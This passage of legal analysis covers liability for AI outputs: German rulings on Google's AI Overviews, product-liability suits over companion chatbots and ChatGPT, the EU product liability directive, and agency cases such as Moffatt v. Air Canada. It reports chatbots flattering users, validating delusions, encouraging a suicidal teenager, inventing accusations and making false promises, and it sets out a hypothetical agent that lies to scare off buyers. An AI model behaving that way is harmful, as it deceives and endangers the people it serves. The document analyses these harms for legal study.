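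Free speech protections did little to help Google. The judges classified the statement about dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects strongly even when it is exaggerated or unfair, but this one rested on a false connection. They added that an algorithm had produced it, so it expressed no one's conviction and Google's interest was mainly commercial.

### What the publishers did not win

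The court rejected two of the publishers' requests, one of which concerned a statement that they worked with a debt collection agency. Google had to show that seriously damaging claims were true, and it could not do so with anonymous customer reviews. But working with a debt collector is not particularly shameful, so the publishers had to show that this statement was false, and they had not done so.

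The other concerned a statement that they sold subscriptions and collected debts by dubious methods. The judges held that neither Overview contained this statement, and that at most readers might infer it. This finding is puzzling because one of the screenshots reproduced in the judgment ends with a warning about a known scheme that sells subscriptions by dubious methods and engages in debt collection.

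Under the order, Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation and must pay 80% of the court costs. But the order is an injunction, which German courts can grant without finding fault. To win damages, the publishers would generally have to prove that Google had been at least careless. The ruling is therefore a limited guide for a company like Wolf River, which wants compensation for lost contracts.

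The order is also provisional, and Google said it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). No appeal decision had appeared by early December 2026.

### Other German courts

In September 2025, a Frankfurt court ruled for Google in a case about AI Overviews. A group of doctors had objected to an Overview about penis enlargement surgery. They argued under competition law that a dominant search engine was unfairly obstructing them by giving patients wrong information, as heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* explains. The judges thought a false Overview could break competition law. But they dismissed the application because the text, read as a whole, was "ultimately not false," according to PPC Land.

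The two decisions are compatible, because the Munich publishers proved that a statement was false and the Frankfurt doctors did not. Munich's approach protects those whom an Overview describes, while Frankfurt's could protect a business that loses customers because of an error about its field, even if the Overview never mentions the business.

A Berlin decision four days after the Munich one is harder to reconcile. A perfume company objected that Google's AI answers named its brands alongside cheaper imitations and linked to the sellers. The court held that users would see the answers as a way of finding information, not as Google's own advertising, according to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026). The answers stayed close to the ordinary search results, and each statement had a supporting link. The legal question was also narrower, because a trademark owner has to show that Google used the brand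 in its own commercial communication.

Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) prefers the Berlin approach, arguing that search engines have always processed information automatically and that treating every summary as the provider's statement would encourage search engines to suppress too much. This is a good reason not to hold Google responsible for every word of an accurate summary. It does not apply to an accusation that appears in no source, a question the Berlin judges did not have to decide.

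Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* finds that German courts are converging on holding providers liable, and cites a Hamburg ruling on a chatbot's fabrication and a Hamm ruling based on unfair competition law. The Berlin decision shows that the courts do not fully agree. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could now decide how far its older rules for search engines apply to systems that write their own answers.

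## The AI system as a defective product

Under *strict product liability*, a company that sells a defective product is liable for the injuries the defect causes, however careful it was. A claimant who sues over a chatbot's design therefore doesn't have to show that anyone at the company knew about the harmful answer. Justice Roger Traynor of California's Supreme Court argued for this rule in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a case about an exploding bottle. As SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains, Traynor reasoned that manufacturers can guard against hazards that the public can't, and can insure against the injuries that still happen. Both reasons apply to AI companies. OpenAI can test ChatGPT before release and spread the cost of an injury across all its customers, while someone who asks it about table salt can do neither.

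US law recognizes three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a fault in one copy, such as a cracked bottle. A design defect is a flaw in the plan, so every copy has it. A warning defect is a missing or inadequate warning. Everyone who uses the same version of a chatbot gets the same software, so claims against AI companies are mostly about design and warnings. A claimant could argue that an answer has a manufacturing defect if it breaks the developer's published rules for the model. Courts would probably resist this, because the developer designed the system to choose its words partly at random, and occasional bad answers result from that design.

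### Two tests for a defective design

Under the *consumer expectations* test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the *risk-benefit* test, the jury weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits, usually by comparing the design with a *reasonable alternative design*, a practical version that would have reduced the harm at an acceptable cost.

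States differ on which test to use. California allows either. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), its Supreme Court held that once a claimant shows the design caused the injury, the company must prove the benefits outweigh the risks. It also held that jurors may judge the design in hindsight. Florida's Supreme Court chose consumer expectations in 2015 and does not require claimants to prove an alternative design. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* requires one and counts only foreseeable risks. An AI company that says nobody could have predicted a model's behavior therefore has a better defense in a state that follows the *Restatement* than in California.

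Suppose a company offers a companion chatbot, a character that users befriend. Over several weeks, a 15-year-old tells it that he wants to die. The chatbot stays in character, says how much it would miss him, keeps him talking and never suggests that he speak to anyone else.

Under the consumer expectations test, his parents would argue that people expect a companion to be warm and sometimes wrong, but not to treat a child's talk of suicide as part of a story. The company would reply that its disclaimers shaped what users expected. It would also cite *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), in which California's Supreme Court reserved this test for products whose safety jurors can judge from everyday experience. The parents could reasonably answer that jurors don't need to understand language models to know how a companion should respond to a suicidal child. The test's main weakness is that expectations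 fall as people learn about a danger. If everyone came to expect chatbots to flatter and mislead, a chatbot that did so could pass the test.

### What a safer chatbot would look like

Under the risk-benefit test, the parents would propose specific changes. The company could train the model to refuse to role-play about suicide. It could add *crisis routing*, in which separate software detects signs of danger, interrupts the character and connects the user with a crisis line or a trained person. It could check users' ages and keep children from using companions. It could also change the training objective so that it no longer rewards the model for pleasing users or prolonging conversations.

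Every design change has drawbacks. Refusals can cut off a teenager who has nobody else to talk to. Age checks collect personal data from adults, and some children will get around them. A different training objective may make the chatbot less popular, which would hurt the company but is a weak reason to keep a dangerous design. OpenAI has shown that changing the training objective is practical. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering, and it partly blamed a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

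The jury should compare the chatbot with and without each change, rather than ask whether chatbots do more good than harm. Suppose that in one month teenagers in crisis have 10,000 conversations with this chatbot, and 500 of them include a dangerous reply. Crisis routing would reduce the 500 to 50, but would also interrupt 100,000 harmless conversations, such as those of teenagers writing sad stories. That is about 220 needless interruptions for each dangerous reply prevented, which most jurors would probably accept. A stricter version that interrupted any conversation mentioning sadness would reduce the 50 to 40 but interrupt 10 million harmless conversations, or nearly a million more for each additional dangerous reply prevented. A jury could reasonably find the chatbot defective for lacking crisis routing, but not for lacking the stricter version.

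An older version of the product can serve as the alternative design. eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen's Fatal Overdose* reports a suit alleging that earlier versions of ChatGPT sometimes refused questions about drug use, while GPT-4o gave a teenager more direct guidance and used his history of drug use to tailor later replies. If the family proves this, OpenAI can hardly argue that a more cautious model was impossible. It could still argue that frequent refusals drive people to worse sources and withhold safety information from those who will take drugs anyway. Later improvements are less useful to claimants. Character.AI stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations in November 2025, but US courts generally don't admit such changes as proof of a defect, though they may admit them to show that a change was feasible if the company disputes it.

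National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) cites Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, on how little developers understand about why a model produces particular words, and suggests that the usual search for an alternative design may not fit AI systems. But a claimant does not need to find the line of code behind a sentence. They can rerun the system with and without a safeguard, as in the test of a missing warning, and a large drop in dangerous replies with the safeguard is good evidence even if nobody can explain any individual answer.

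### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, is the most detailed American ruling on these questions. It sets out Megan Garcia's allegations about the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who began using Character.AI in April 2023. Judge Anne Conway had to assume the allegations were true at that stage. Sewell talked mostly with characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. He became withdrawn, quit his basketball team and wrote that he could not go a day without one of the characters. His therapist, who did not know about the app, thought social media was the cause. His parents took his phone away in February 2024. Five days later he found it and told the character that he could "come home" to her right now, and he took his own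 life after the character encouraged him to come.

The final exchange would have been hard for crisis routing to catch because neither message mentioned death. Software that checked one message at a time would probably have missed the risk. But Garcia also complained of earlier remarks that characters had made about suicide, so a system that checked the whole history would have had more evidence.

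On May 21, 2025, Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others go ahead, including those for strict liability, negligence and wrongful death. She held that the defendants owed Sewell a duty of care because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control. She also allowed the failure-to-warn claim, since Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known the dangers. Eric Goldman asks how an in-app warning would have reached a parent who did not use the app. A notice in the app store or a message to parents might have reached such a parent. App stores had listed the app as suitable for 12-year-olds until August 2024.

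### Is a chatbot a product or a service?

Strict liability applies to products, while someone injured by a service usually has to prove carelessness. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, said it provided a service, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its court filings, according to National Law Review. The best argument for this view is that strict liability developed for physical goods such as cars and water heaters. The *Restatement (Third)* defines a product as tangible property, though it adds items such as electricity when companies distribute them in a similar way. An online chatbot runs on the company's computers, changes often and adapts to each user, which makes it seem more like a tutor than a tool. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman argues that intangible things should never count as products.

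Claimants reply that the reasons for strict liability also apply to intangible products, because a chatbot company releases one design to millions of people who can't inspect it. Courts have split over social media. In 2023, a California state judge held that Facebook is more like a service than a product. The same year, a federal judge there declined to classify whole platforms and instead considered whether each challenged feature resembled a physical product. In an earlier case, a man injured by a Lyft driver claimed that the design of Lyft's ride-hailing app had distracted the driver, and a Florida court held that the app was a product.

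Conway followed the second approach. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) observes that this lets a claim proceed without settling whether software in general is a product, and exposes companies to costly demands for internal tests and design records even if they win. These demands burden companies with good defenses, but the records are also the evidence that victims of AI most often lack. If a court decides that a chatbot is a service, the claimant can still sue for negligence and will often rely on the same alternative designs.

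### Is the complaint about the design or the content?

Even if a chatbot is a product, the ideas it communicates may not be. *Winter*, the case about the mushroom book, distinguished a book from its contents, and other courts have refused to treat the ideas in films and video games as products. Conway therefore allowed Garcia's product claims only as far as they arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app."

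She treated the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content as matters of design. She reasoned that the conversations may ultimately have harmed Sewell, but that the alleged design defects had made those conversations possible. According to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), other claimants also present bad outputs as faults in an AI system's architecture and safeguards.

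Goldman calls the distinction "completely nonsensical." He argues that designing an app is a form of expression, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. He also argues that a missing age check can't be a defect because the First Amendment forbids the government to require one. The Supreme Court considerably weakened this last argument a month later, when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. That ruling concerned sexual material, so age checks for ordinary conversation are still open to argument, but Garcia's complaint included sexual conversations with a child.

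His second point is harder to answer for chatbots than for social media, because the company's model also generates the content. A claimant can describe a missing age check or reporting button without quoting any answer, but has to quote the model's answers to show that it is too flattering. Using answers as evidence of a defect is still different from objecting to the ideas in them. If a company trained its model to agree with users, and the model endorses one user's fear of vaccines and another's belief that his mother is a spy, the complaint is about the tendency to agree, whereas an objection only to a chatbot's opinion on vaccines is about content.

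### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit because its users have a right to receive the chatbot's words. The argument has support because courts protect listeners as well as speakers, and the Supreme Court has extended First Amendment protection to video games, which let players talk with invented characters. Large damages could also lead companies to withdraw chatbots that most people use safely.

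Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, as a beer seller had once been allowed to challenge a law against selling to young men. But she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. She wrote that the defendants had compared chatbots with other protected media without explaining "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech." She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI tool decide which posts to remove.

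The American Enterprise Institute's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) and FIRE, a free speech group, criticized the ruling. Goldman thinks words are speech by definition and the question is who is speaking. That seems right, and answering Barrett's question doesn't settle what readers may receive. But Conway did not rule that the output is unprotected, and in July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal the point early.

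Garcia's better argument was that the First Amendment would not protect harmful outputs of this kind even if they were speech (Law360, *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, 2025). People can be liable for libel and fraud, even though both consist entirely of words. A requirement to check ages or provide a crisis line doesn't target any particular opinion. The constitutional objection is strongest when a claimant wants the model to stop discussing a subject.

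A company that defends an AI output as its own speech can't easily claim under Section 230 that someone else provided the words, and it looks more like a publisher in a defamation suit. Goldman suggests that relying on users' rights let Character Technologies avoid taking a position on who was speaking. OpenAI faces the same First Amendment dispute in the suit over the Florida State University shooting.

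### Google's part in the case

Garcia also sued Google, where Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed a conversational model called LaMDA. In 2021 Google refused to let them release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies, and they left to start Character.AI. Google later supplied the company with computing services, and in 2024 it paid $2.7 billion in a deal to license the company's model and rehire the founders.

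Garcia sued Google as a component supplier, under the same rule that could apply to sellers of datasets. Conway held that Character.AI's use of technology Google had published would not make Google a supplier. But Garcia also alleged that Google had provided the company with intellectual property, AI technology and the computing power it needed, and Conway found this enough to let the claim go ahead. She also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly helped to distribute a defective product, because Google's own researchers had warned that users might read too much into a model's words.

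A Google spokesperson said that the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it (Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Supplying computing power is a doubtful basis for holding Google liable, since the app also needs electricity and nobody would blame the power company. A model is much more plausibly a defective component. The ruling does not make anyone who supplies a model strictly liable for whatever others build with it, as Goldman warns it could, because Garcia still had to prove a defect and alleged an unusually close relationship between Google and Character.AI. But a developer whose model encourages delusions in every app that uses it should not escape liability just because a different company's name is on the app.

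Neither Google's liability nor the speech defense reached a jury. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), Garcia agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google in January 2026, and the judge dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or ask to reopen it. ABC 17 News reported that the companies settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas at the same time, and that the terms were not immediately available. Conway's order remains useful to other claimants, but other courts don't have to follow it.

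### The coordinated cases against OpenAI

On February 3, 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a request to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026, JCCP 5431). One judge would handle the common questions before trial, but each family would still have to prove its own case. OpenAI supported coordination, while Adam Raine's parents opposed it. Their dispute with OpenAI over "misuse" would now go to the coordinating judge. The order paused the cases until the state's court system assigned a trial judge.

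The lawyers who requested coordination list several features they consider defective, including a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, flattery, prompts to keep the conversation going and constant availability. Some of these support stronger claims than others. Constant availability is useful to nearly everyone, so shutting a chatbot down at night would be a strange remedy. Flattery is much harder to defend, and OpenAI has shown that it can be reduced. Memory can increase the danger by feeding a delusion, but it can also help a system detect that a user's condition is getting worse.

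One of the coordinated suits comes from the murder-suicide mentioned earlier. Stein-Erik Soelberg had spent hundreds of hours talking with GPT-4o before he killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, in August 2025. She took no part in those conversations, but courts extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders decades ago. Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court (*Lyons v. OpenAI*). The estate alleges that ChatGPT's memory and its tendency to agree with users deepened his belief that his family was spying on him and trying to kill him. It relies on the consumer expectations test, arguing that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to validate paranoid delusions and so endanger particular people, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

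On April 13, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause *Lyons* because the state case covered the same events. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes his reasoning that whether the model encouraged violence against Adams is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged Soelberg's suicide. What OpenAI should have warned about also depends on which of those risks it knew of. This distinction could help OpenAI as well as the estate, since evidence that it knew about the danger of suicide doesn't prove that it knew about the danger of murder. Seeborg did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whether it was defective.

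According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. The order would impose design changes directly instead of leaving them to damages suits.

### The EU's new directive

In Europe, legislators have settled the dispute over whether software is a product or a service. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the 1985 product liability rules, explicitly covers software, whether installed or accessed online. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists AI systems among the products covered. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

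A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the people the product is meant for, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. This standard resembles the consumer expectations test, and the victim doesn't have to propose an alternative design. Releasing a safer version later does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

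AI companies can still argue that content falls outside the directive, because its preamble excludes information as such, including the contents of media files and e-books. A company could compare a chatbot's answer to the Austrian newspaper's advice on horseradish, which the Court of Justice refused to treat as a defect in the newspaper. The comparison is weaker for a chatbot, because the newspaper only carried advice that a person had written, while a chatbot is designed to generate answers. A court could treat dangerous advice as a sign that the software is defective without treating the advice itself as a product.

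The rules on evidence may matter more to victims than the definition of a product. Suppose a woman is poisoned in 2028 after following a chatbot's advice. Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results, while protecting its trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume this if she shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction injured her during ordinary use.

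She normally still has to prove that the defect caused her injury, but the court presumes this if the injury is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. If she faces excessive difficulty even after disclosure, especially because of technical complexity, she needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The company can rebut any presumption. It can also escape liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though countries may limit this defense. The relevant time includes the period when the company controlled the product, so a developer that keeps updating a model can't rely only on what scientists knew at its launch.

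The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage, and the loss of data that the victim did not use professionally. It excludes damage to the product itself and to property used only for professional purposes. Purely financial losses, invasions of privacy and discrimination cannot support a claim by themselves, and only people can claim, not companies. A user who was poisoned or a teenager with a diagnosed illness could therefore claim under the directive, but Wolf River Electric could not have done so for its canceled contracts. A politician shown in a fake sexual image would need to prove a medically recognized psychological injury or use privacy law.

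Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Germany's cabinet approved a bill to do so in December 2025. A directive doesn't by itself let a person sue a company, so a victim in a country that misses the deadline would have to rely on the old law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on fault-based AI claims, which leaves those claims to national law.

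### When a deployer becomes the manufacturer

Under the directive, a manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else make it, or presents it as their own by putting their name or trademark on it. A company that builds a diet chatbot on another firm's model and sells it under its own brand is the manufacturer of the chatbot, even if it wrote only the system prompt. The model's developer can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer. None of these companies can exclude their liability to the victim by contract.

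Someone who makes a *substantial modification* to a finished product can also become its manufacturer. Product safety rules may define the term. If they don't, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and create a new hazard or increase the risk. Training a general model to act as a therapist would probably qualify, unless its developer had planned for that use, but changing a chatbot's name would not.

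The modifier is liable as a manufacturer if it made the change outside the original manufacturer's control and then put the result on the market. For a fine-tuner, this may depend on where it does the work. A company that downloads a model and trains it on its own computers is probably outside the developer's control. If it uses the developer's fine-tuning service, the developer arguably consented to the change and remains responsible for the result. The modifier can avoid liability by showing that its change did not affect the defective part. That will often be hard with a language model because fine-tuning on one subject can change the model's behavior on unrelated ones, as the experiment with flawed computer code showed.

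American law reaches a similar result through different rules. A company that sells another firm's product under its own name generally counts as the manufacturer, and a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that someone substantially changed the product after the sale. Courts have not yet worked out what counts as a substantial change to a model.

### Bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. It would establish in federal law that AI systems are products, a question that now takes up the first year of many cases. A deployer could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Defendants could still raise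 a First Amendment defense, because Congress can't remove it by statute.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, would instead protect developers from some suits over mistakes made by professionals, such as doctors, who use their tools, if the developers publish information about how their models work and where they fail. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

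## Vicarious liability: answering for what an AI system does on one's behalf

*Vicarious liability* makes one party answer for another's wrong, usually an employer for an employee's. It can spare a claimant from having to show that people at the company were careless, as in a negligence suit, or what was wrong with a product, as in a suit over a defective product. If a pharmacy's clerk carelessly tells a caller that sodium bromide is a fine substitute for table salt, the pharmacy has to pay for the poisoning, even if it chose the clerk well and trained her properly.

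The clerk must have committed a tort herself. If her advice was reasonable given what she could have known, the pharmacy isn't vicariously liable for it. She must also have been doing her job. An employer is liable when its delivery driver hits a cyclist on his route, but usually not when he has borrowed the van for a weekend trip. Breaking the rules doesn't by itself take a worker outside the job, so a company can't avoid liability by showing that it told its drivers not to speed. The employer must also have the right to control how the worker does the job, not only the result. A homeowner therefore usually isn't liable for the careless driving of a plumber she has hired.

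Agency is a wider relationship, in which one person (the *agent*) agrees to act for another (the *principal*) and under the principal's control. An agent's promise binds the principal if the agent had authority to make it, or had *apparent authority*, meaning that the principal's own conduct gave outsiders good reason to think the agent had authority. A principal can be liable on the same basis for false statements that an agent makes to customers.

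These rules exist for practical reasons. The employer profits from the work, chooses and supervises the worker, and can insure against mistakes that the worker could not pay for. The same reasons apply equally to a pharmacy that replaces its clerk with a chatbot.

### Whose carelessness does the company answer for?

Vicarious liability is easy to apply when a person did the wrong, as when the xAI employee edited Grok's instructions. An AI system can't commit a tort, because only a person can owe anyone a duty of care. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US agency law, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so they are neither principals nor agents. If the pharmacy's chatbot gives the bromide advice, there is no careless clerk for whose fault the pharmacy could be liable. The victim has to look for a person whose earlier carelessness led to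 the advice, and may find that everyone involved took reasonable care.

This could reward companies for using worse systems. Suppose a pharmacy's clerks give a careless, dangerous answer once in 1,000 calls and a chatbot does so once in 500. Over a million calls, the clerks endanger 1,000 people and the chatbot 2,000. The pharmacy is liable for any injuries the clerks cause, but it is liable for injuries the chatbot causes only if the victim can trace them to a defect or to someone's carelessness.

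Several scholars have proposed judging the system's conduct as if a person had done it. Mihailis Diamantis, in *Employed Algorithms* (2023), would treat an algorithm as a company's employee if the company has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. Ryan Abbott, in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), would compare what some computers do with what a reasonable person would have done. A court would then ask whether the chatbot was doing the pharmacy's work, and whether a clerk who gave the same answer would have been careless. If the answer to both is yes, the pharmacy would pay damages. A pharmacy whose chatbot made fewer dangerous mistakes than its clerks would pay less, so it would still gain by switching to a safer system.

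The hard part is choosing the imaginary person whose standard the system should meet. A clinic's chatbot should probably meet the standard of a nurse, but a general chatbot has no obvious human counterpart. In the bromide case, a nurse would probably have asked what the substitute was for, but a well-read friend might not have, and OpenAI would say that it promises no more than a friend in its terms. The human standard can also be too low. Software can check a prescription against every known drug interaction in a second, so a company that left out this check might be careless even though no clerk could have done it from memory.

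Vicarious liability is even harder to apply to torts that depend on a state of mind. A reporter who accused Robby Starbuck of a crime and invented the sources would clearly be lying. Judging Google's AI as if it were that reporter would make actual malice much easier for public figures to prove. It would also attribute a lie to a company when nobody there had lied, which the constitutional rule exists to prevent.

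Herbosch (*Liability for AI Agents*, 2025) doubts that AI agents need a new body of tort law. He argues that these systems, which act with little human oversight, mostly resemble traditional products and that negligence and product liability need only targeted changes. For example, he would classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, and he compares the difficulty of proving that an AI system caused harm to that of proving that a doctor's mistake did. His changes would help someone poisoned because of a chatbot, but would do less for someone who only lost money, because product liability rarely covers purely financial losses.

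### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on whether a company answers for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after traveling, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept requests after the trip. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words," but Air Canada refused the refund.

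Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and he called this "a remarkable submission." People often attribute his phrase to the airline. The argument would have been weak even if a human had given the information, because companies are generally liable for what their representatives tell customers about prices.

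Rivers decided the case without using vicarious liability. He held that the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website, so the airline had made the statement itself. The claim was for *negligent misrepresentation*, so Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and carelessly made, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

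The finding of carelessness rested on little evidence. The airline didn't say what kind of chatbot it was, and the decision doesn't discuss how anyone had built or tested it. Rivers in effect inferred carelessness from a wrong answer that the airline could not justify, which is close to judging the chatbot as if it were a clerk. Judge Cason refused to make that inference in Mark Walters's case against OpenAI. A company with a good testing record and a lawyer might have persuaded Rivers otherwise.

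Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. It may not have gone beyond those cases at all, because Air Canada's chatbot gave its answer before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. If the chatbot used fixed replies, someone at the airline probably wrote the wrong one.

### A chatbot's promise in Hangzhou

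A Chinese court reached the opposite result in December 2025. Early that year, a user named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and received wrong information about a campus. When he challenged it, the chatbot replied, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan," or about $14,000, and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court, according to City News Service's *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000. Court Says It Doesn’t Have to Pay*. It acknowledged the mistake only after he showed it official admissions documents. Liang sued the company behind the chatbot in that court for 9,999 yuan.

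The court has not published the judgment, but the law firm King & Wood Mallesons summarized it in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), working from the court's announcement. The court held that an AI system can't make a legally binding promise, because Chinese law gives that power only to people and organizations. It also held that the chatbot was not the company's agent, representative or messenger, because there was no evidence that the company had set it up to convey an offer of compensation, and Liang could not reasonably rely on text that everyone knows to be uncertain.

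Liang's claim over the wrong information failed too. The court classified the chatbot as a service, so he had to prove fault. It held that the company had taken reasonable care by displaying prominent warnings and using the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy. Chinese law does not require such companies to guarantee that every answer is true. The court added that a system offering health care, counseling or emotional companionship would have to meet a higher standard. It also stressed that Liang had suffered no actual harm. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

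Both tribunals refused to treat a chatbot as a person, yet Moffatt won and Liang lost. Treating each chatbot as a human clerk would explain both results. Air Canada put its chatbot on its own website to answer questions about its own fares, so a customer had good reason to think that a statement about refunds had the airline's authority. A help desk clerk who promised to pay 100,000 yuan of her employer's money if her answer about a campus was wrong would probably not bind the employer, since few customers would believe she had the authority. The Hangzhou court's broader reason, that AI text is too uncertain to rely on, would be a bad rule for a case like Moffatt's because it would let a company disown whatever its own sales chatbot told customers.

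### A software company as the employer's agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the alleged agent is a company, not its software. Workday sells tools that employers use to screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. He sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

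In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Workday argued that the statutes apply to employers and employment agencies, and that it was only a software vendor. But the statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that a vendor can be such an agent if employers delegate to it work they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants.

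Lin gave no weight to the fact that software rejected the applicants. If that mattered, she reasoned, an outside firm whose staff screened applicants could escape discrimination law by selling a program that did the same thing. Her rule doesn't cover all software. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet has no part in deciding whom to hire.

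She also gave the example of a vendor that secretly designs its tool to exclude graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using the tool don't know this, so they have not discriminated intentionally. Unless the vendor counts as an agent, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Ordinary vicarious liability makes the principal liable for the agent's wrong, and Lin's reading also makes the agent liable for its own. In June 2026 she applied the same idea to California's discrimination law. Workday had argued that its liability depended on its customers' liability, but she held that it is directly liable for what it does on their behalf, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.

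No court has found Workday liable in *Mobley*, and Lin treated Workday as the agent, although Hilbert cites the case as one in which a court held a company liable as a principal for its AI agent. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the case to continue on claims of *disparate impact*, which means that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, whatever anyone intended. Disparate impact suits AI systems well because the claimant can prove it from results, without finding a careless or prejudiced person, but the claimant needs data on those results. The court preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action on the age claims in 2025, and in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to order the production of two key categories of evidence that the plaintiffs wanted, according to CDF Labor Law (2026).

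### Who is the principal?

An employee usually has one employer, but an AI system takes direction from several parties. Suppose a user tells a shopping agent to buy a used bicycle as cheaply as possible. The deployer has instructed the agent, through its system prompt, to bargain hard, and the developer's training has made it willing to bluff. The agent tells other buyers that the seller deals in stolen goods, to scare them off. The seller could claim that any of the three was the agent's principal.

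Courts have faced a similar problem with workers whom one firm lends to another. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v. Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbor authority had hired out a crane with its driver, who carelessly injured someone. The hirers could tell the driver what to lift, but not how to work the controls, so the House of Lords held that the harbor authority was still his employer. English courts have since allowed a victim to hold both firms liable when both controlled the work. By this reasoning, the user who asked for a cheap bicycle chose the task, while the deployer and the developer decided how the agent would do it.

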